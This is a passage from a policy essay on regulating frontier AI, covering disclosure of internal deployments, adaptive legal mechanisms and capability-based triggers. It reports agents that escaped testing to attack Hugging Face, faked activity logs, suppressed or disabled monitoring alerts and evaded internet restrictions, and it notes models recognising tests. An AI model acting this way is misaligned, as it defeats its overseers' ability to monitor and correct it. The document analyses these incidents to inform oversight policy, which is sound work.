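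Readers could correct for this if they knew how often a model recognised tests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report results from evaluations of test recognition. But the recognition rate is also hard to measure, because a model can notice a test without saying so.

**Weaker monitoring** removes some of the evidence that would reveal the problem. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of deception. This works only while the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. According to the Associated Press' account of California's complaint, OpenAI published research in autumn 2026 which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

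Agents can also interfere with the records. During the Hugging Face attack, some faked parts of their activity logs. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. So when a company reports that its monitors raised no alarm, it may not know whether nothing went wrong or an agent got past the monitors.

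A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, so once models solve nearly all of them, it can no longer show how much better a new model is. A rise from 98% to 99% might reflect a small improvement or a very large one. Charnock and colleagues note that even RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two demanding tests of AI research and programming, may be close to this point for the most capable models.

A benchmark can also overstate a model's ability if the model saw the test questions in training. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) therefore proposes that companies that rely on benchmarks to show compliance with a rule should disclose when the test was last updated, how hard its problems are, and whether anyone has checked for this kind of contamination. Questions still in use could stay secret, since publishing them would spoil the test. This requirement seems easy to add to any disclosure law, and it would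 at least show readers which scores to ignore.

Better testing also creates risks. OpenAI had turned off the safety filters on the models that escaped so that it could measure their hacking ability accurately. A government that demands realistic tests of dangerous abilities also needs to know how securely companies run them.

### What stays inside the company

According to OpenAI, the models that attacked Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The law did not yet require a public report on the unreleased model. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their risk assessments of models they used internally, but legislators replaced this with confidential summaries. So the public cannot find out whether any company had warned the state that an incident like this might happen.

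Internal use also matters because AI companies increasingly use their best models to build the next ones. Charnock and colleagues describe how a faulty or compromised model in that role could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successor. Tests of the successor just before release might come too late to reveal this, especially if the internal model had helped design them.

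The present rules leave the content of internal-use reports largely to the company. SB 53 does not specify which facts the summaries must include. Neither does the EU's Code, which asks for a description of how a company has used a model, including in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions, some of which call for numbers:

- What share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to these internal models?
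- Do the models usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What proportion of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review?
- Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors?

Answers to these questions would be much easier to compare across companies than general statements that the risk is acceptable. They could also show that a company was moving a growing share of its computing to internal models and letting them run for longer without direction. That would be a sign to officials that AI was taking over AI research, perhaps months before any new product appeared.

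Publishing all of this could expose a company's research strategy, and news that one company had shifted computing to internal work might push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders, and publishing summaries. They would have companies report test scores after every major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that is sooner. Tying reports to updates would avoid the long waits that a fixed quarterly schedule allows.

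Companies have already released some information of this kind voluntarily. Before releasing Mythos, Anthropic published detailed test results and disclosed a large increase in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also said that an earlier version, Mythos Preview, had made its staff about four times as productive on average. But Anthropic chose what to reveal and when.

Even full answers would leave out whatever a company did not know about its own systems. David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A summary written before his visit could not have warned officials about these flaws, because Anthropic had not yet found them.

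## How can a rule be built to change after it is passed?

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and California can close that gap only by passing another law. SB 53 requires a yearly review only of the definitions that lawmakers expected to become outdated, which determine the models and companies it covers.

An *adaptive mechanism* is a part of a law that lets the law's content change after it is passed, without a wholly new law. The table compares the common ones, along with scheduled reviews, which usually need a new law to have any effect. Rules that take effect automatically when a stated condition occurs work differently, because lawmakers make the whole decision in advance.

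| Mechanism | Who starts the change | Who decides | Time needed | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency definition (US) | The agency | The agency, subject to the courts | Often a year or more | A new president drops it, or a court strikes it down |
| Delegated act (EU) | The European Commission | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting, then normally 3 to 6 months | Nobody starts it |
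| Scheduled review | The calendar | The legislature | About a year after the report in California | Nobody acts on the report |
| Sunset clause | The calendar | The legislature | Fixed in advance | Deadlock ends a useful law, or routine renewal keeps a bad one |
| Outside standard | A standards body, often at a regulator's request | The standards body, then the regulator | Often several years | It arrives late |
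| Time-limited trial | A company | The regulator | Months | The results change nothing |

### A definition that aged

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 calculations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From January 2027 a state agency could have changed the computation threshold, but the cost threshold would have stayed in the statute, rising only with inflation. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups, since earlier versions had a definition that was easier to update.

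DeepSeek-R1 made the cutoff look outdated. The figure of under $6 million for its base model, V3, is correct if it covers only chip time. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 counts 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, or $5.576 million. The company later put the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, for a total of about $5.9 million. These figures exclude salaries, earlier experiments and chip purchases, so a new company could not have built R1 from scratch for $5.9 million.

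For SB 1047, though, the narrow figure is roughly the right one, because the bill also counted only the computation used in training. R1's figure was about one-seventeenth of the cutoff, so the bill would not have covered the model even if DeepSeek had understated the cost tenfold.

A bill without the cost cutoff would not have covered R1 either. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses at a time by the number of text fragments it trains on, and then by six. For V3 this gives 37 billion × 14.8 trillion × 6, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold and a third of the EU's. Lowering the threshold enough to cover R1 would also have covered Meta's Llama 3 70B, a much weaker model that used about twice as much computation.

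Winter and Bullock are right that an agency can update a definition without a new bill. But here the agency would have needed the power not only to change the number but also to choose a different measure, such as results on tests of dangerous abilities.

### Definitions set by an agency

A US federal agency normally changes a rule by publishing a proposal, inviting comments, answering them and issuing a final version, which companies can challenge in court. This is usually faster than passing a contested law, but it can still be slow. The 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order was temporary, and Caputo notes that the Commerce Secretary was supposed to replace it. The Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule, which the next administration abandoned.

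The fate of that rule also shows a general weakness of agency rules. An administration can write a definition without a vote in Congress, so the next administration can usually remove it the same way. A threshold in a statute is harder to change, whether to improve it or to discard it.

### Thresholds amended by delegated act

The European Commission (2025) explains that changing the AI Act generally takes new legislation, but that it can amend certain parts itself through *delegated acts*, which are binding rules it adopts under a power the legislature has given it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary", for instance because better algorithms or more efficient hardware have made it outdated. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of a model's ability.

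Article 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure*, sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts chosen by the member states, adopts the act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by three months. An objection from either blocks the act. If both say before the period ends that they will not object, the act can take effect sooner.

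Even without drafting time, three months is longer than the seven-week break-even point in the earlier example. The Commission can act faster on a single model. It can decide that the model poses systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, however little computation the developer used. The Commission could have used that power on a model like R1. But Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the Act's wording suggests, because it gives a clear cutoff to an AI Office with few staff and many models to consider.

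The main weakness is that the Commission has no deadline for reconsidering the threshold. It decides for itself when a change is necessary, and Article 51 does not require it to explain leaving the figure unchanged. The threshold in the European Commission's *Article 51*, as amended up to 27 July 2026, is still 10^25, almost two years after the Act entered into force. Keeping it may be right, since it still covers the largest developers, but outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission chose to keep it or neglected to review it.

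Delegated acts can change much of the Act's detail, including the list of high-risk uses of AI, the required technical documents and the criteria for systemic risk, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173*. Delegated acts cannot change the decision to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock point out that this choice has already caused confusion, because it is often unclear whether a modified model is a new model, with a full set of duties, or a new version of the old one. California's law avoids some of this confusion by placing most of its duties on the company.

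### Reviews that end in a report

The AI Act also sets a timetable for reviews. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, in the version that applied in April 2026, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses and the list of banned practices. It must report on the Act's supervision system by August 2028 and on the whole Act by August 2029, and then every four years. After these reviews, the Commission proposes amendments only if it thinks they are necessary.

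The Commission has to go through the legislature to change which practices are banned. When "nudification" apps, which make fake intimate images of real people, became widespread, legislators added a ban on such systems to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The package entered into force in July 2026, and the ban applies from December. That is about a year after the package was proposed, even though the bill moved quickly and hardly anyone opposed the ban in principle.

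California's review is more frequent but has less force. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The recommendations go to the legislature, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department cannot change a definition itself. An ordinary California law takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes, so a change recommended in January 2027 would probably not take effect before 2028.

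*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies review their AI rules every three or six months. Nobody has tested this proposal. It makes sense for an agency that can change its own rules, but sending more reports to a legislature that passes one set of laws a year would achieve little.

Research on other kinds of regulation gives some idea of what makes reviews work. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, found few US health, safety and environmental programmes that both revised their rules when new knowledge appeared and worked to produce that knowledge. One sets the federal limit on fine particles in the air. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review such limits every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee, and the agency can then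 issue a new limit itself. After a disputed change in 1997, Congress also paid for a large research programme on how particles damage health.

Even this system has often run late. The EPA set particle limits in 1987 and did not revise them until 1997, after the American Lung Association sued and won a court-ordered deadline. A review date seems to work best when someone outside the agency can enforce it.

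SB 53 sets a date for its review, but the review lacks other features of the air-quality system. The department that conducts it has no power to act on the result. The department may also lack some of the best evidence, because the Office of Emergency Services may not be allowed to share companies' confidential summaries with it. Legislators could fix this second problem by adding one sentence to the law to permit the sharing.

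### Sunset clauses

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The law professor Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws suit new and uncertain risks because legislators can act early and decide again once they know more. A draft federal AI bill contains a sunset clause.

An expiry date does not guarantee that legislators will review a law carefully. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the US government demand business records in terrorism investigations, was originally due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed it several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When the provision came up for renewal in 2015, Congress banned the bulk collection. The deadline forced a vote, but earlier votes had changed much less because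 the public and many members of Congress did not know what the government was doing. This is a good argument for combining expiry dates with disclosure.

Useful laws can also expire by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks with the government. Despite support from both parties, it lapsed at the end of September 2025 as the government shut down, and Congress did not revive it until November. If a disclosure law lapsed this way, the government would lose its source of information about the technology just as legislators were deciding what to do next.

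A sunset clause therefore makes more sense for a restriction. In the earlier worked example, restricting AI early had an expected cost of 4.6 if the government always repealed the restriction once it learned the technology was safe, compared with 6.4 for waiting. A sunset clause could provide that repeal, but if an unnecessary restriction sometimes survived and cost the full 10, restricting early would have a lower expected cost than waiting only if at least two-thirds of unnecessary restrictions expired.

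Ending a necessary restriction matters more than keeping an unnecessary one. Suppose every unnecessary restriction expired on time, but deadlock sometimes ended a necessary one too, and the full harm of 200 followed. A 9% chance of this would be enough to make early restriction as bad as waiting.

The legislature can reduce the danger of deadlock by making renewal the default. Under Article 97, the Commission's power to amend the AI Act lasts five years from August 2024, but it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke it at any time. The disadvantage is that a power will continue indefinitely if nobody monitors it.

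### Standards and trials

A law can also leave technical detail to an outside body. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and relies on European standards organisations to work out how to meet them. If a company follows a standard that the EU has officially published, it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The organisations can revise a standard without changing the Act, and their committees include engineers who know the technology. But many of those engineers work for the companies that will have to follow the standard, and voters have little influence over them.

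The standards for high-risk AI came too late, which the European Parliament and Council gave as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. They postponed the main duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready. As Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Omnibus Talks Lock in Fixed Deadlines* reported during the negotiations, Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which gave companies certainty but meant that the standards might again not be ready in time.

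Time-limited trials let a government learn before it settles a rule. The AI Act provides for them mainly through the *regulatory sandbox*, in which a company tests a new system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a regulator. (This is narrower than the sandbox in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which opens whole sectors to a technology.) The 2026 amendments let the AI Office run a sandbox for the whole EU and allow more kinds of high-risk system to be tested in real conditions. They also gave member states an extra year, until August 2027, to set up national sandboxes, according to Your AI Reference.

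National authorities must report each year on what they have learned from their sandboxes, including any need to revise the Act. What happened to other reviews could also happen to these reports. Sandboxes also give priority to small companies, so they will probably reveal more about medical software or hiring tools than about frontier models. A government could instead test a disclosure rule itself, by choosing beforehand how to measure its effects and when to decide whether to keep it.

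### What US law allows

Under the *nondelegation doctrine* in US constitutional law, Congress may not give away its power to make laws, but it can let an agency fill in the details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law on this ground since the 1930s, and in 2025 it rejected such a challenge to a fund that subsidises phone and internet access. If Congress instructed an agency to keep the definition of "frontier model" in line with the most capable models, the instruction would probably survive.

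In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. So an agency with the power to define terms for a reporting rule could not safely use that power to create a licensing system.

For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron deference*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still respect a statute that expressly lets an agency define a term, so Congress can write a flexible AI law if it says which terms the agency may define. If it leaves "frontier" vague and hopes the agency will update the meaning, a court could impose a different one.

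Most recently, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Congress had often given such commissions broad powers because their members had some protection from the president. Members of an AI commission that wrote binding rules would probably not have that protection now.

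The ruling leaves agencies' power to write rules intact. Justice Gorsuch wrote in a separate opinion that the same powers now belong to officials "who answer to the President". He doubted that Congress would have delegated so much if it had expected this, and warned that a president could use several agencies at once against a business out of favour. A threshold in an AI rule could therefore change with each election, or a president could change a definition to help or punish a particular company. The ruling matters less for a Commerce Department rule, because the president could already dismiss the department's leaders.

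The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority vote, before an agency can act. If the commission had to include members of both parties, a supermajority rule could force the president's party to win over at least one opponent. It would also slow the agency down, which defeats much of the purpose of a flexible rule.

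Congress cannot copy the EU's solution, in which either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, because the Supreme Court ruled out this kind of veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). To cancel an agency's rule, both houses of Congress must pass a measure that the president can veto, and presidents will rarely want to cancel a rule that their own officials have just written. These limits apply to federal agencies, while a state that wants its own agency to update a threshold is bound by the state's constitution.

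### How much should a legislature leave open?

Flexible rules make planning harder for companies, which schedule large training runs months in advance and need to know which rules will apply. SB 1047's fixed cost cutoff looks like a mistake in hindsight, but it gave small companies a guarantee that no agency could revoke. Winter and Bullock accept that unelected officials would gain significant power over an important technology. They think the benefit justifies this, and they would limit the power to specific matters and have Congress and the White House oversee it. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the White House will have plenty of control, so preserving a role for Congress will be harder.

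As a compromise, the legislature could set a default threshold and a range within which the agency could move it. The law could limit changes to training runs that begin after a notice period, and require the agency to publish its reasons each year even if it changes nothing. Companies would know the strictest rule they might face, and courts would have a clear limit to enforce. The law could also let the agency designate an individual model that falls outside the range, as the Commission can, since DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen outside any plausible range.

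How much freedom an agency should have to change a definition also depends on what the law requires of the companies that meet it. If an agency sets the threshold for a disclosure law too low, a few more companies will have to write reports until it corrects the mistake. The same mistake in a licensing law could stop those companies from releasing their models, so the legislature has a much stronger reason to vote on that threshold itself.

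## Can stronger duties be written in advance and set off by a trigger?

A legislature can vote on a restriction years before anyone needs it by writing a *trigger* into the law, a condition that brings a further duty or power into force once it is met. Companies then know what they may face, and officials do not have to win a political argument in the middle of an emergency. The hard part is finding a condition that can be measured, occurs early enough, and is not easy for a company to argue its way out of.

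### From company promises to law

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if an AI model has capability X, and to delay training or release if those safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

In his main example, X is the ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. With the model's help, someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist knowledge, would have more than a 10% chance of success. A company with such a model could release it only in a form that reliably refused to give this help, and would have to store its weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A company that could not do both should not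 release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky's later *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six abilities that might justify such commitments.

The design appeals to people who disagree about whether or when a dangerous ability will arrive, because it requires safeguards only when the ability does. If it never arrives, companies pay for little more than testing. Karnofsky thought the design suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

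He expected companies to try the idea voluntarily first. Standards bodies and auditors would then formalise what worked, and lawmakers might be able to use it after about two years. Two years later, the law has adopted only parts of the design. California, New York and Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the company chooses both the trigger and the response. The EU sets the trigger itself, at 10^25 calculations, but it mostly requires developers to assess, reduce and report risks. None of these laws automatically stops a release when a model reaches a stated ability.

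Xavier proposes automatic triggers for public bodies that use AI. Certain AI abilities, incidents or signs of misuse would lead to tighter access controls, independent review or suspension. Nobody has tested this idea either.

### The parts of a trigger

Every trigger has six parts, and leaving one out of a law makes a later dispute about it more likely. The table shows these parts in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, which the company applied to its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026.

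| Part | OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws |
| Who measures | OpenAI, with automated tests and expert assessments |
| Threshold | Working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or new attack strategies carried out from only a general goal |
| Who declares it crossed | OpenAI, advised by a group of its own leaders |
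| What follows | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| How the restriction ends | OpenAI decides that the safeguards reduce the risk enough |

OpenAI fills every role here. A law could divide the roles, for example by having the developer run the tests, a government institute repeat some of them, and an agency declare the result. The division matters most for declaring the result and ending the stronger duties, because those decisions cost the company the most money.

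Lawmakers also have to choose between an automatic duty and a power that an official may use. A reluctant government can't easily block an automatic duty, but the duty needs a clear measurement to trigger it. A discretionary power works better when the evidence is mixed, but it has no effect if nobody is willing to use it.

### Compute, capability, incidents or use?

| Trigger based on | When the answer is available | Main strength | Main weakness |
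|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training starts | Easy to state and check | Says little about what a model can do |
| Tested capability | During or after training | Closest to the danger itself | Results are often ambiguous |
| Incidents | After something goes wrong | Hard to dismiss | May come too late |
| Use | As people start relying on a model | Captures risks that depend on access | Only the company may know the facts |

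DeepSeek-R1 fell below the compute thresholds in both SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also have caught much weaker models, so compute is a poor basis for restricting models but a better one for deciding when to test them. According to the version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from October 2024 the company had to fully reassess its models after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of improvements made after training. The interval had been three months, but the company found that this led staff to put frequent testing ahead of good testing.

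Tests can understate or overstate a model's abilities. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or because it recognised the test. It may also pass because it memorised similar problems in training.

An incident trigger avoids most of these arguments, but it is suitable only if the first incident is likely to be survivable. Including near misses would set off the trigger earlier.

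Triggers based on use are less familiar. Anthropic's policy has one for "high-stakes sabotage", which depends partly on how heavily people rely on an AI system and how much access it has to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore be below the threshold when used as a chatbot and above it when used to help train its successor.

### How early must the trigger be?

A government that waits until a model is dangerous before it starts to respond will be late by however long the response takes. Suppose the measured quantity doubles every *D* months and the response takes *L* months. By the time the response is ready, the quantity will have doubled *L*/*D* times, so the trigger has to sit at

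danger level ÷ 2^(*L*/*D*)

When a quantity keeps doubling, the safety margin has to grow much faster than the response time. If the quantity doubles every four months and the response takes a year, it will double three times before the response is complete, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the danger level. If the response takes two years, the trigger must be set at one sixty-fourth.

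METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, gives a concrete case. Suppose a government decided that the danger begins at projects that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. (The figure is invented, and nobody has shown that danger begins there.)

The right trigger depends on how fast the time horizon is growing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute, using METR's 80% success rate, and Anthropic both later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

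| Doubling time | Trigger if the response takes 1 year | Trigger if the response takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9 hours | 33 minutes |
| 4 months | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 196 days | 44 hours | 12 hours |

A government that trusted the slowest estimate would set a one-year trigger at 44 hours. If the fastest estimate were correct, AI would reach 160 hours about five and a half months later, and the response would be more than six months late.

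The formula also assumes that someone notices the crossing at once. If models are tested every three months, one could cross just after a test and go unnoticed for almost three months, so the government should add three months to *L*. With a four-month doubling time, that lowers the one-year trigger from 20 hours to about 12. A new model can also be well past a threshold that its predecessor had not reached.

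An early trigger catches many models that are harmless today. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January table, so a 2.5-hour trigger would have gone off by then. It would be hard to justify banning such a model because of what its successors might do two years later, but much easier to justify drafting the emergency rules, hiring staff and testing more often. A law could therefore have several triggers, with preparation at the lowest and restriction at the highest. Preparation shortens *L*, so the restriction can wait longer. A government that could respond within a month could wait until AI reached a time horizon of about 135 hours.

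Anthropic's original policy had a safety margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer, which is worth about 2.6 doublings in the formula. The company removed the fixed figure in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. That is a fair criticism of the number six, but a margin is still needed.

### What if nobody can measure it?

A model may already have reached the 20-hour trigger in the example. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR also said its June results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. A legislature that had adopted this trigger therefore couldn't reliably tell whether it had been met, because 20 hours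 is just beyond the range of the only instrument for measuring it.

Even below that range, the figures can be revised. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. With a four-month doubling time, that correction alone could shift the date a threshold is crossed by more than five weeks.

A law therefore has to say what happens when a test result is unclear. If officials must prove that a model has crossed the threshold, better models may not trigger the rule because the tests have become too easy for them. If the company must prove that its model is still below the threshold, a weak test hurts the company and gives it a reason to pay for a better one. Placing the burden on the company seems better for cheap safeguards, but it is much harsher for a ban on release, since the company might be unable to prove that its model is below the threshold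 however safe the model was.

Lawmakers could also specify in advance what will replace a test, such as expert assessment, once the leading models solve nearly all of its problems. Otherwise, the trigger could stop working when it is most needed.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Companies have been trying out self-imposed triggers since 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company promised to pause training and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

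The trigger changed Anthropic's behaviour at least once, in May 2025, when it led the company to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company would not have become so good at blocking such requests without the policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of the policy, so he is well informed but not neutral.

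Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- **Competition.** If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may be less safe.
- **Ambiguous results.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time it ended.
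- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but US policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Unachievable safeguards.** The higher levels might have required protection against the best state hackers, which a RAND report described as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky adds a reason that matters even more for lawmakers. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause and badly damaged the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

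Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but limited its promises to delay to two narrower cases, one where it has a clear lead over its competitors and one where all of its leading competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams. The company also promised regular public reports on risk. It has since updated the policy, most recently in May 2026.

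In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong, an online forum, critics replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answered that he had always seen these policies as a route to regulation and had always discussed escape clauses. His 2024 essay does suggest releasing a company from its promise if a less careful rival is close to overtaking it. But readers of Anthropic's own policy had some reason to expect a firmer commitment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the policy's first version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and that the company widened the exception in the second.

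Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then decided that an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

A binding trigger would solve part of this problem, because a company could not rewrite it and its domestic rivals would face the same rule. Anthropic itself says that third parties should probably decide which developers must prove their models safe, and whether the proof is good enough. But a national law would not bind foreign developers or make the tests clearer. Legislators should also know when they vote that a law demanding a safeguard nobody knows how to build would amount to a ban.

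SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped the pledge, but the law probably made no difference. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law, so the pledge was in a policy the company treated as voluntary.

### OpenAI declares Astra critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including outside training and testing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to cross the threshold. The company began a restricted release two days later.

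The evidence was fairly strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In a separate assessment by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

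This shows that a company will sometimes declare that its model has crossed a threshold that triggers burdensome duties, even with a product waiting for release. The burden was limited, though. OpenAI's framework required better safeguards, and the company itself decided they were good enough 25 days after its first warning. It initially gave the model's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and other layers of protection were meant to catch the rest.

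An earlier version of OpenAI's framework was worded more strictly. As Karnofsky described it in 2024, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its risk, after safeguards, scored "high" or below. The test in the later version is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both tests could lead to the same decision, but the later one leaves more to judgement. A law with similar wording would in effect leave the decision to whoever interprets it.

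The safeguards also had drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Why did companies pause?

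OpenAI paused some work in 2026, but the threshold was not the main reason. The company cited both the attack on Hugging Face in July and the early evidence about Astra. After the attack, it stopped *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place.

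Other pauses that year also came after something had gone wrong. In August, a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models. Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

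Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The 2026 pauses do not clearly refute his prediction, since they were responses to events and the companies chose when to end them, but they do weaken the claim that a pause is commercially impossible. A law that mandated a pause of a few weeks after a serious incident would require something companies have already done.

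### False alarms, missed alarms and low scores

The Hugging Face attack also revealed a gap in OpenAI's triggers. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below "Critical". The framework requires safeguards before release at High, but adds a duty to control the risks of development itself only at Critical. Yet Sol took part in a real attack during an internal test. The rating may have been correct, but the duty that covers development did not apply at that level.

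A government can reduce missed alarms by acting on weaker evidence, but it will also raise more false ones. In the earlier worked example, a restriction cost 6 and prevented a harm of 200, so restricting is worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above 3%. With a threshold that low, "we cannot rule it out" is a sensible standard. If a mistaken restriction is hard to lift and ends up costing 20, the threshold rises to about 9%. A clear way to end the restriction therefore lets a government act on weaker evidence.

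A company that measures whether it has crossed a threshold has an incentive to find that it has not. Suppose crossing the threshold would cost the company $1 billion (an invented figure) in delayed sales. California's maximum fine for a false statement is $1 million, which would hardly affect the company's decision whether to lie, even if the state were certain to find out. Usually the company would not need to lie, because when the results are ambiguous it can choose the more convenient reading in good faith.

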